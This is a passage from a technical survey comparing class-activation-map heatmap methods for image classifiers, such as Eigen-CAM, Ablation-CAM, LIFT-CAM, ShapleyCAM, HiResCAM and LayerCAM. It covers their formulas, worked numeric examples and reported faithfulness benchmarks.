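Opti-CAM is far ahead on the first two measures, which are close to what it optimizes, and last on the other three. Its heatmaps are more spread out, which hurts its insertion and deletion scores because, according to Zhang and colleagues, those tests favor small, compact maps. They also argue that a heatmap can explain a classifier well without matching the object's outline, which is a fair defense of the result in the last row.

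The optimized coefficients are chosen to maximize the masked image's score, not to preserve the original score, and in more than nine cases out of ten the masked image scored higher than the original. The heatmap therefore shows how to alter the image to raise its score, which may differ from what the network relied on in the unaltered image. An unrestricted search can find adversarial masks, which raise the score without revealing any evidence a person would recognize. Restricting the mask to a combination of coarse activation maps should make this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

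### Eigen-CAM leaves out the class

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, used neither gradients nor altered images. Arrange the activation maps in a matrix O, with one row for each of the Z locations and one column for each channel. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a matrix, gives a list v of one number per channel, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Out of all such lists, v is the one that makes the values of O·v largest in total, measured by the sum of their squares. The heatmap is

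L = O·v, or L_ij = Σ_k v_k A^k_ij

Eigen-CAM is a weighted sum of activation maps, with v_k as the coefficient of map k, although Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) say in *MetaCAM* that it doesn't follow the general formula. Its calculation doesn't use y^c or any layer after the maps, so the heatmap is the same for every class.

In the two-map example, the first map has a 4 at the top left, and the second has a 2 at each bottom location. The squares of the first map add up to 16 and those of the second to 8, and the maps don't overlap, so v is 1 for the first map and 0 for the second. The heatmap is therefore 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The top-left location supports a class with weights of 2 and −1 but is evidence against a class with weights of −1 and 2, yet the heatmap is the same for both.

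The sign of v is also arbitrary, since O·v and −O·v have the same sum of squares. If all the activations are non-negative, one sign gives a heatmap without negative values and the other gives its negative, which a ReLU would set to zero everywhere. Software therefore has to fix the sign before applying the ReLU.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM localizes objects on ImageNet better than earlier methods for four of five networks. With VGG-16, its error was 47.7%, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM's error includes every picture that the network misclassified, while Eigen-CAM's counts only wrong boxes. Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62% of correctly classified pictures, and Eigen-CAM's was right for about 52% of all pictures. Misclassified pictures may be harder to draw boxes for, so these figures don't prove that Grad-CAM localizes better, but Eigen-CAM's lower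 reported error isn't evidence that it does better either.

The Eigen-CAM paper presents it as a strength that the method's heatmaps don't depend on the class. VGG-16's top two predictions for one picture were "dogsled", with a probability of 0.543, and "collie", with 0.133. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, which the paper counts as a success. When two pictures were altered slightly so that VGG-16 misclassified them, Eigen-CAM's heatmaps barely changed, while Grad-CAM's did. The paper infers that such alterations mainly affect the fully connected layers.

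This stability is a limitation for someone trying to understand the mistake. If the network's prediction changes and the heatmap doesn't, the heatmap can't explain the change. Eigen-CAM can show what dominates a layer's activations, and so whether the layer responds to the object at all. It also works on networks without classes. But it can't show why a network scored one class above another. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a variant, EigenGradCAM, that adds gradients to make the heatmap depend on the class.

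The difference can be hard to see in pictures with one prominent object. Of the six older methods that Sahar and colleagues tested on photographs of flowers with ResNet-50, Eigen-CAM had the smallest average drop, at 31.3%, but it also raised the network's confidence least often, in 3.8% of the pictures. They suggest that it highlights the whole flower, which retains the evidence but doesn't single out what distinguishes one species from another.

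### ADAPT-CAM selects channels for each image

Sahar and colleagues' ADAPT-CAM uses gradients, but it addresses a weakness that many gradient-free methods share with Grad-CAM. Hundreds of weak channels can each add a little to the heatmap and together blur it. ADAPT-CAM reduces the influence of these channels by an amount set separately for each image.

It first estimates how far to trust each channel's gradients. Let E_k be the sum of the squared gradients in map k, and let Q_k measure how quickly the gradients change, with more weight on strong activations. Computing Q_k takes one additional backward pass. The trust factor is approximately

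t_k = (1 + λQ_k/E_k)^−p

It is close to 1 when the gradients are steady and smaller when they change quickly. The method computes λ from the typical ratio of E_k to Q_k in the image, and p from how steeply E_k falls from the strongest channel to the weakest. It uses gradients of the class probability, not the logit. In a network whose later layers use only ReLUs, the logit is linear for small changes, so any change in the gradients that Q_k measures must come from the softmax.

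The next quantity is local contrast, D^k_ij, which is the difference between an activation and the average of its neighborhood, divided by the neighborhood's standard deviation. The size of the neighborhood also depends on the image. Each channel then gets a score:

w_k = t_k Σ_ij ReLU(g^k_ij) D^k_ij

Because D^k_ij ignores the sign of the difference, a location where the channel's activation is unusually low can add as much to the score as one where it is unusually high.

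Finally, ADAPT-CAM ranks the channels by w_k and plots the running total of the scores. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. The method finds the rank T where the curve bends most, defined as the point farthest from a straight line between the curve's two ends. It multiplies the score of the channel at rank r by exp(−(r − 1)/T) and divides by the total to get α_k^c. For ResNet-50, T averaged 219 of 2,048 channels. At that value, the channel ranked 220th keeps 37% of its score and the one ranked 1,000th keeps about 1%. Every channel with a positive score gets a positive coefficient, and no coefficient is negative. The heatmap is the weighted sum, lightly smoothed.

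Sahar and colleagues tested ADAPT-CAM on 500 ImageNet pictures. With ResNet-50, its average drop was 19.1%, compared with 41.2% for Grad-CAM++, the best of the older methods. With DenseNet-121, it was 16.8% against 38.9%. ADAPT-CAM also had the best insertion and deletion scores on both networks, but these leads were no larger than the standard errors. On two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of using convolutions, it scored best on all four measures, with clear leads in deletion.

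They also removed or changed one component at a time, using DenseNet-121 and 250 pictures. The average drop was 10.9% for the full method, 13.2% with a hard cutoff instead of gradual fading, 16.2% without channel selection and 18.5% without local contrast. Adapting to each image seems to matter less for some settings than others. With DenseNet-121, p was almost the same for every picture, and fixing it at 1 raised the drop only to 12.6%.

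The size of ADAPT-CAM's lead over older methods is less certain than the standard errors suggest, because of an unexplained difference between two of those methods. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give identical heatmaps on its final activation maps. Both had an average drop of 12.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but Sahar and colleagues report 54.1% for Grad-CAM and 64.9% for XGrad-CAM. Sahar's team may have taken the maps from just before the network's final ReLU, where the gradients can vary within a map, or used different settings for the two methods.

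## Should a coefficient measure a map's contribution to the score?

Score-CAM tests a channel by hiding parts of the image, so its coefficients also reflect how the network reacts to unfamiliar pictures. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, left the image alone and removed the activation maps inside the network, one at a time. Their method sets every value of map k to zero, runs the remaining layers again and records how far the class score falls. The coefficient is this fall as a fraction of the original score:

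α_k^c = [y^c − y^c(without A^k)] / y^c

Every coefficient has the same divisor, the score, so normalizing the heatmap cancels it if the score is positive. A negative score reverses the sign of every coefficient, which could matter to someone who wants a heatmap for an unlikely class.

Removing the map measures its contribution in the saturated example, where the gradient is 0. The score falls from 1 to 0 without the map, so the map gets a coefficient of 1.

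In a supplement to the paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) compared the method with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet's validation images. For every method, they kept the same number of each heatmap's brightest pixels and hid the rest. The table gives the average percentage drop in the class probability, so lower is better.

| Network and share of pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
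|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 30% | 38.9 | 43.4 | 60.0 |
| VGG-16, 50% | 34.5 | 40.3 | 53.3 |
| AlexNet, 30% | 77.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| AlexNet, 50% | 76.6 | 80.4 | 79.4 |

Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM by about 4 to 6 points. The poor result for Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 contradicts the paper that introduced Grad-CAM++. Desai and Ramaswamy explain that the earlier comparison let each method keep a different number of pixels, which favored the method with the larger bright area.

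Fu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for Ablation-CAM on VGG-16. Masking the highlighted regions lowered the class probability by 48.4% with Ablation-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM, and people recognized the highlighted class about 70% of the time with either method. Ablation-CAM needs a separate pass for each of the 512 maps, so it took 0.735 seconds per image, compared with 0.021 for Grad-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues report that a later version, Ablation-CAM++, saves time by removing maps in groups.

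### Maps that overlap or depend on each other

Removing one map at a time can mislead when two maps carry the same evidence. Suppose that each of two maps has a single location with an activation of 1, and that the score is

y^c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Either map alone is enough to bring the score to 1. Removing just one of them doesn't change the score, so both get a coefficient of 0. The heatmap is blank, although the two maps together account for the whole score.

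The opposite error occurs when the score requires both maps, as in y^c = ReLU(a + b − 1) with a = b = 1. Removing either map lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each map gets credit for the whole score, and the credits add up to 2.

| Maps present | Score if the maps duplicate each other | Score if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

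The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging a map's contribution over every order in which the maps could be added. With duplicates, the map added first raises the score by 1 and the other raises it by 0. Each map comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. When both maps are necessary, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. In both cases the values add up to the score.

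For a layer with K maps, the Shapley value of map k is

φ_k = (1/K!) Σ_orders [y^c(earlier maps and k) − y^c(earlier maps)]

where maps that haven't arrived yet are zero. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, list four properties that no other way of dividing the score has together. A player that never changes the result gets nothing, and two players with identical roles get the same amount. The values add up to the difference between the full result and the result with no players. And if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

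These properties make the division fair in a precise sense, but both maps get 0.5 whether they duplicate each other or depend on each other. Someone who wants to know how the score would change without the first map needs the removal result instead.

### LIFT-CAM and its approximation

Jung and Oh used this idea to derive the coefficients instead of inventing another rule for them. They began with a linear model of the score:

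g(s) = α_0 + Σ_k α_k^c s_k

Here s_k is 1 if map k is present and 0 if the method has set it to zero, and α_0 is the score with all the maps at zero. The model should match the network's score when all the maps are present and stay close to it when some are missing. Jung and Oh argued that a linear model suits class activation maps because the heatmap is a linear combination of the activation maps. They chose the Shapley values as the model's coefficients and used them as the weights in the general form.

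Exact Shapley values can't be computed for a layer with 512 maps, because there are 2^512 possible combinations, but sampling random orders of the maps gives an estimate. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, the average drop in the class probability was 28.2% with one random order and 27.5% with 100. On PASCAL VOC, going from one order to 100 reduced the average drop from 22.9% to 16.7%. Jung and Oh concluded that heatmaps improve as the coefficients approach the Shapley values. But each order requires hundreds of passes through the later layers, so they looked for a faster method.

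Their method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT, an older technique that compares each unit's value with a reference value. Instead of the slope of each ReLU at its current input x, DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the reference input x_0 and x:

m = [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x_0)] / (x − x_0)

The reference state for LIFT-CAM is the one in which all the activation maps are zero. A single backward pass combines these slopes into a multiplier m^k_ij for every activation, and the coefficient is

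α_k^c = Σ_ij m^k_ij A^k_ij

In the example with duplicate maps, the input to the ReLU is 1 − a − b. It has fallen by 2, from 1 in the reference state to −1 now, while the ReLU's output has fallen by 1. The average slope is therefore 0.5, whereas an ordinary gradient would be zero, and each map gets 0.5, the correct Shapley value.

The shortcut isn't always exact. If the first activation is 3 instead of 1, either map is still enough by itself, so the Shapley values remain 0.5 each. But the ReLU's input now falls by 4, from 1 to −3, so its average slope is 0.25, and LIFT-CAM gives the first map 0.75 and the second 0.25. The total is right, but LIFT-CAM splits it in proportion to the activations. But in a network such as ResNet-50, where everything after the last maps is linear, LIFT-CAM's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

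Jung and Oh estimated the Shapley values for VGG-16 from 10,000 random orders and compared each method's coefficients with them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The table shows these similarities and how the heatmaps performed on ImageNet.

| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Brightness in the box (%) |
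|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.443 | 0.089 | 47.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.435 | 0.097 | 49.1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.088 | 47.9 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.435 | 0.100 | 51.1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.469 | 0.087 | 51.9 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.471 | 0.087 | 52.4 |

LIFT-CAM is best on every measure, but its lead over Ablation-CAM is tiny. Its main advantage is that it needs one backward pass instead of 512 forward passes. It also did better than Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about pictures, with an average drop of 14.1% compared with Grad-CAM's 16.7%.

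The results don't show that closeness to the Shapley values makes a heatmap good. On PASCAL VOC, Ablation-CAM's coefficients had a similarity of 0.888 to those values, and its heatmaps had an average drop of 25.5%, where lower is better. Grad-CAM++ had a similarity of 0.329 and an average drop of 17.2%, almost the same as LIFT-CAM's 17.15%. Jung and Oh caution that average drop tends to favor heatmaps with large values, so this may explain part of Grad-CAM++'s result.

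### Counting the activation twice

Using the linear model's coefficients in the heatmap counts the size of the activations twice. In the linear model, α_k^c multiplies s_k, which is 0 or 1, so the coefficient has to be the map's entire contribution. That contribution already includes the size of the activations, but the general form multiplies it by the activations themselves.

For example, suppose a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The first map has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 1 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Their class weights are 1 and 4, respectively.

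| Quantity | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the peak | 4 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Class weight | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 1 |
| Peak in the original class activation map | 4 | 4 |
| Peak with contributions as coefficients | 4 | 1 |
| Peak with contributions divided by ΣA^k | 1 | 1 |

Each map adds 1 to the score, and the original class activation map shows the two locations as equally bright. Using the contributions as coefficients makes the second location a quarter as bright as the first. Dividing each contribution by the sum of its map's activations makes the two locations equally bright again.

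The weights 1 and 4 are slopes, since they give the change in the score per unit of mean activation. Multiplying the slopes by the activations gives the contributions, and the general form already does that multiplication.

Using contributions as coefficients also makes the heatmap depend on a channel's arbitrary scale. Suppose we multiply every value in the second map by 4 and divide its class weight by 4. The network computes the same scores, and the original class activation map still shows 4 and 4, but the heatmap that uses contributions changes from 4 and 1 to 4 and 4. This violates implementation invariance, which Fu and colleagues list among the properties that researchers ask of an explanation. It requires that two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation.

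As published, neither Ablation-CAM nor LIFT-CAM corrects its coefficients for a map's size. Ablation-CAM divides by the class score, which is the same for every map, and LIFT-CAM adds up the contributions within each map without dividing. On ResNet-50's final maps, removing a map changes the class score by the same amount whichever other maps are present, so the two methods give identical heatmaps for any class with a positive score. Those heatmaps generally differ from the original class activation map.

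Fu and colleagues come closest to a reply. By their account, the original definition of Ablation-CAM has the size of the map in the divisor, but Desai and Ramaswamy roughly set that size equal to the class score. Fu and colleagues used the sum of the activations instead:

α_k^c = [y^c − y^c(without A^k)] / ΣA^k

They proved that with this divisor Ablation-CAM matches the original class activation map on pooled networks, apart from the constant 1/Z. The method also meets their sensitivity axiom exactly, but not their conservation axiom. Because of overlaps between maps and the biases of the later layers, the maps' totals on VGG-16 missed the class score by an average of 14.5% of its value, compared with 5.1% for XGrad-CAM.

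The same divisor would repair LIFT-CAM. In the saturated example, the map's contribution is 1 and its activation is 3, so the coefficient is 1/3, the average slope of the score as the activation rises from 0 to 3. A coefficient can therefore account for saturation and still be a slope, if the slope is averaged over the whole path from absence to presence, not measured only at the current point. The division needs care in layers with negative activations, where a map's activations can sum to nearly zero.

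Counting the activation twice may do little harm in practice. On ResNet-50's final maps, the methods differ only in that Grad-CAM's coefficients are the slopes and Ablation-CAM's are the contributions, so comparing them there is a nearly clean test. When Desai and Ramaswamy kept the brightest 20% of pixels, the class probability dropped by an average of 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. It rose for 29.7% of the images with Ablation-CAM and 29.9% with Grad-CAM. They had expected similar results because ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers after its maps.

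One possible reason is that the extra factor of activation size suppresses hundreds of faint maps that would otherwise blur the heatmap. The test also can't detect the error in the example above, because it measures whether the brightest pixels are enough for the network to recognize the class. Two regions can both be among those pixels even if the heatmap gets their relative brightness wrong.

The distinction does change how to read the similarities Jung and Oh reported. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM produce slopes, but Shapley values are contributions, so the coefficients would differ from the Shapley values even if both methods were perfect. In the pooled example, the slopes are proportional to 1 and 4 and the Shapley values are 1 and 1, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.86. XGrad-CAM's similarity of 0.406 is therefore weak evidence of how well it estimates contributions. A fairer comparison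 would first multiply each method's coefficients by ΣA^k.

### Dividing the score among locations

The double counting disappears if Shapley values are computed for locations instead of maps, because a location's contribution can serve directly as its brightness. In Shap-CAM, Zheng and colleagues treat each location in the last convolutional layer as a player and use its Shapley value as the heatmap's value there. For a location that hasn't been added yet, the method substitutes the average value of the activation maps. The heatmap has no coefficients, so it doesn't fit the general form.

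Zheng and colleagues chose Shapley values partly to account for interactions between locations. Two locations might raise the class probability when both are present but lower it when only one is. Shapley values cover every combination of locations, but estimating them requires sampling many random orders of the locations. With 196 locations, each order takes about 196 passes through the later layers.

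Cai replaced the sampling with a formula. ShapleyCAM also treats each location, with all the channels' activations there, as a player. If the heatmap uses a separate coefficient at every location, its value at each one can equal that location's Shapley value, which Cai calls the game-theoretic property. Averaging the coefficients over each map gives up that property but retains the shape of the activation maps. Cai calls this the content-reserved property and defends it by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while activation maps preserve the image's layout more dependably.

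To get a formula, Cai approximates the score with a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a point using its derivatives there. The simplest version uses only the gradients g^k_ij. The effect of adding location (i, j) is then the same whichever locations are already present, so it is also the average over all orders:

φ_ij = Σ_k g^k_ij A^k_ij

This is HiResCAM's heatmap before the ReLU. Averaging the gradients over each map turns it into Grad-CAM's. On the final maps of a network that ends in global average pooling, averaging leaves the gradients unchanged, so both properties hold. If the score is the logit, the result is the original class activation map.

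This gives Grad-CAM a theoretical basis only for pooled networks. In other networks, the averaging is an additional step that doesn't follow from the Shapley value, and Grad-CAM's heatmap doesn't show the locations' contributions. The expansion also describes the score only near the network's current state, so it is least reliable for the cases in the Shapley average where nearly every location is zero.

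Cai also uses the framework to argue that the outer ReLU should be applied after the sum over channels. That sum is the location's Shapley value, and a positive value means that the location as a whole supports the class.

### Adding the second derivatives

The first-order formula ignores interactions, so ShapleyCAM adds the second derivatives of the score. Let v be the list of all the activations, v_j the same list with everything outside location j set to zero, and v_S the list with only the locations in a set S present. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of activations. Adding location j to the set S changes the score by approximately

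g·v_j + ½ v_j·Hv_j − v·Hv_j + v_S·Hv_j

Only the last term depends on which locations came earlier. Over all possible orders, each other location comes before j half of the time, so v_S averages (v − v_j)/2. Substituting this cancels the terms that contain v_j twice and leaves

φ_j = g·v_j − ½ v·Hv_j

The coefficient at each location is therefore the gradient minus half of the corresponding entry of Hv, and ShapleyCAM averages it over the map:

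α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij (g^k_ij − ½ [Hv]^k_ij)

A variant called ShapleyCAM-H skips the averaging.

Suppose one channel has two locations with activations of 2 and 3, and the score is their product, 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so multiplying each by its activation gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the score. The entries of Hv are also 3 and 2. The correction subtracts half of each from the gradients, leaving coefficients of 1.5 and 1 and contributions of 3 and 3. These are the exact Shapley values, because whichever location is added second raises the score from 0 to 6, and each is second in half the orderings. ShapleyCAM-H would show these contributions, but ShapleyCAM would average the coefficients to 1.25 and show 2.5 and 3.75.

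ResNet-50's final maps hold 100,352 activations, so the full Hessian would have about 10 billion entries. But the formula uses only the product Hv, which takes one extra backward pass to compute. Cai's run over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 took 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM, 30 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM.

Cai tested the method on eight convolutional networks and four Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer. The main measure was ADCC, which combines the average drop, how similar the heatmap stays when the network is given only the highlighted parts, and how little of the image the heatmap covers. A higher ADCC is better. Cai used all the methods to explain the same score, the logit plus the logarithm of the class probability.

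| Network | Random coefficients | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| VGG-16 | 46.40 | 78.14 | 78.25 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 46.12 | 76.49 | 76.64 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.52 | 80.64 | 80.70 |
| Swin-T | 45.42 | 75.14 | 75.19 |

ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, and higher than every other method in the comparison on nine. But its lead over Grad-CAM was at most 0.15 points, while Grad-CAM's lead over random coefficients was around 30 points. On ResNet-50, the gain came from slightly smaller and more consistent heatmaps. ShapleyCAM preserved the class probability no better than Grad-CAM, with an average drop of 13.85% compared with 13.84%.

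The structure of the networks probably explains why the correction did so little. The layers after the maps that Cai used in this comparison are linear or, in VGG-16, piecewise linear because of the ReLUs. A logit's second derivatives are therefore zero except where the linear pieces meet, so the correction must come from the class probability. For the same reason, ShapleyCAM doesn't solve the saturated example.

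The second derivatives should matter more when the later layers are curved. Cai also took maps from earlier in the last block of the Swin Transformers, so that more of the block's nonlinear operations came after them. With these maps, ShapleyCAM and most of the other methods did no better than random coefficients. Cai suggests that simple polynomial approximations may not capture self-attention, which combines information across patches.

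## Can one coefficient per map show where the evidence is?

A scalar coefficient can't make one part of an activation map count for the class and another part against it, whether it measures a slope or a contribution. But some networks, such as VGG-16, have position-specific weights, so the same pattern can raise a score at the top of the picture and lower it at the bottom.

Suppose a layer has one 2 × 2 map, active at two locations, and the score is three times the top left activation minus the bottom right one.

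| Location | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Grad-CAM term | XGrad-CAM term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The top left location adds 6 to the score and the bottom right one subtracts 2. Grad-CAM's coefficient is 0.5 and XGrad-CAM's is 1, and both methods show the two locations as equally bright. Any other positive coefficient would do the same, and a negative one would leave the map blank after the ReLU. Ablation-CAM would correctly measure the drop in score from 4 to 0 when the map is removed, but it would also spread that drop evenly over both locations.

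A scalar can even highlight a location that has no effect on the class score. If the bottom right weight were 0 instead of −1, the average gradient would be 0.75, and Grad-CAM would assign 1.5 to both locations.

### Multiplying location by location

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

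L^c_ij = ReLU(Σ_k g^k_ij A^k_ij)

Each map's coefficient is now a grid the same size as the map. In the example, the products are 6 and −2, and the ReLU keeps only the 6, at the top left.

For one kind of network, these products are exactly the terms of the score. Suppose the last activation maps feed directly into a single fully connected layer, with a weight w^k_ij for each activation and a bias b:

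y^c = b + Σ_k Σ_ij w^k_ij A^k_ij

Each activation appears once, multiplied by its weight, so the gradient is the weight:

g^k_ij = w^k_ij

Before the ReLU, HiResCAM's value at a location is therefore

S_ij = Σ_k w^k_ij A^k_ij

and the values over all locations add up to y^c − b. The network adds up the same products to get its score, and HiResCAM only groups them by location. The ReLU then keeps the locations that raised the score. In the same network, Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a map with their mean, which isn't part of the network's calculation.

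The guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer of a network with one fully connected layer after it. Draelos and Carin make no such promise for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or for earlier layers. The reason is that a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a location has an activation a of 3 and the score is

y^c = 1 − a + 2·ReLU(a − 2)

The score is 0 and its slope is 1, so HiResCAM marks the location as evidence for the class, with a value of 3. But setting the activation to zero would raise the score to 1. A weaker property holds in every network. If the later layers can't use a location, its gradient is zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank.

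HiResCAM and Grad-CAM also give the same last-layer heatmap in many common networks. Draelos and Carin prove that both match the original class activation map in networks with global average pooling, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets.

### What people see in the two heatmaps

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin therefore built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that had no global average pooling and ended in one fully connected layer. They trained these networks to recognize the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC 2012 and made heatmaps for its 1,449 validation images.

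The first experiment measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet version ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The reference was in effect HiResCAM's own heatmap, so these figures confirm that averaging the gradients changes the heatmap but don't test HiResCAM independently.

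Grad-CAM outlined objects better than HiResCAM. Its overlap with the hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet version and 29.4% on the DenseNet version, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a measure of faithfulness, because a network may use evidence outside the object's outline, such as the tracks under a train.

They also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the ResNet version, without saying which method had produced which. In total, 42 workers took part, with five judging each pair. The workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, as bigger for 16, and as more focused on the object for 18. For pictures of people, for example, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 65% of answers and HiResCAM in 22%.

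So the heatmap that looked more convincing was the less accurate account of the calculation. In one picture, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the scene. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for two lung abnormalities fell on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM's fell on the lungs. These are selected examples, but they show that averaging can hide a network's reliance on the background or make a sound network look misguided.

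### Heatmaps over parts the network can't see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection on networks that they had prevented from using part of the image. They began with theory. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer with K filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps to zero, and drew the filters and the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If K is above 20, Grad-CAM's expected value at any location satisfies

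E[L^c_ij] ≥ [(K − 20)/√K] · √(P/16π) · (τ²/Z) · ‖m‖

Here P is the number of locations after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values in the patch beneath the location. The right side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that can't affect the network's output.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Each map's coefficient is an average of random weights and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum in the unseen half is too. The expected value after the ReLU is positive only because the ReLU replaces negative sums with zeros. A given unseen location would be blank in about half of these random networks. The theorem also applies to networks before training.

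The experiment with a trained network is stronger evidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took a version of VGG-16, fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its final activation maps to the first fully connected layer, and trained it on ImageNet. Convolutions mix neighboring pixels, so the top 5 rows still received information from lower in the image, and only the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image) could not affect the score. The network still classified reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

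They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the unseen part. They made the first set by joining pieces of two ImageNet photographs and the second with an image generator. The table gives the size of the heatmap (the square root of its summed squared values) in the unseen part as a percentage of its size in the whole image.

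| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A completely uniform heatmap would score 49, the square root of 0.24, because these percentages are not shares of the total brightness. Most methods thus gave the unseen animal much less weight than the visible part, but every method with scalar coefficients gave the animal some weight. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform heatmap, as expected of a method that doesn't use the layers after the maps.

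Better coefficients don't remove the problem. Ablation-CAM measures how much each map contributes to the network's score, and a map that detects fur on the visible animal does contribute. Its coefficient multiplies the whole map, so it also brightens the fur on the unseen animal.

Ordinary networks don't have the weights for the lower half of each map set to zero, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a single linear layer has been the usual ending since ResNet, but this doesn't show that their theorem covers most modern networks. ResNet averages each map before that layer, so the layer has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero.

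### Finer maps from earlier layers

*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a separate coefficient for each location to obtain finer heatmaps from earlier layers. In VGG-16, maps from the last layer of the third block have 56 × 56 values, 16 times as many as the final 14 × 14 maps.

Scalar coefficients work poorly on these early maps because early channels detect simple patterns that occur all over a picture. A channel for vertical edges may respond to a dog's legs and to the fence behind it, and a scalar scales both responses equally. When *Poly-CAM* tried scalar coefficients on single early layers, the heatmaps highlighted things all over the image. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) also found more noise in Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps from the first two stages of a ResNet.

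LayerCAM uses the gradient at each location and sets negative gradients to zero:

L^c_ij = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(g^k_ij) A^k_ij)

If stronger edges on the legs would raise the score for "dog" and stronger edges on the fence would not, the legs stay bright and the fence disappears. The same channel can therefore help outline the object without highlighting every other edge. LayerCAM also leaves blank any location that the later layers can't use.

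Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before adding up the channels, so evidence against the class can't cancel evidence for it at the same location. Its values therefore don't add up to the score, even in the networks covered by HiResCAM's proof.

Jiang and colleagues reported that LayerCAM's heatmaps were more reliable than earlier ones for locating and outlining objects. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) tested faithfulness layer by layer on a ResNet-34 that identifies speakers from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They blanked the parts of the spectrogram where each heatmap was brightest and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. Early drops count more toward the score, and a higher score is better.

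| Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 15.50 | 12.58 | 10.27 | 9.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.14 | 9.40 | 8.90 | 10.12 |

LayerCAM was well ahead in the early stages, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead in the last one. However, Xu and colleagues' formula for LayerCAM doesn't clip the gradients, so it is the same as HiResCAM's. The result therefore supports per-location coefficients in general more than it supports LayerCAM's version of them.

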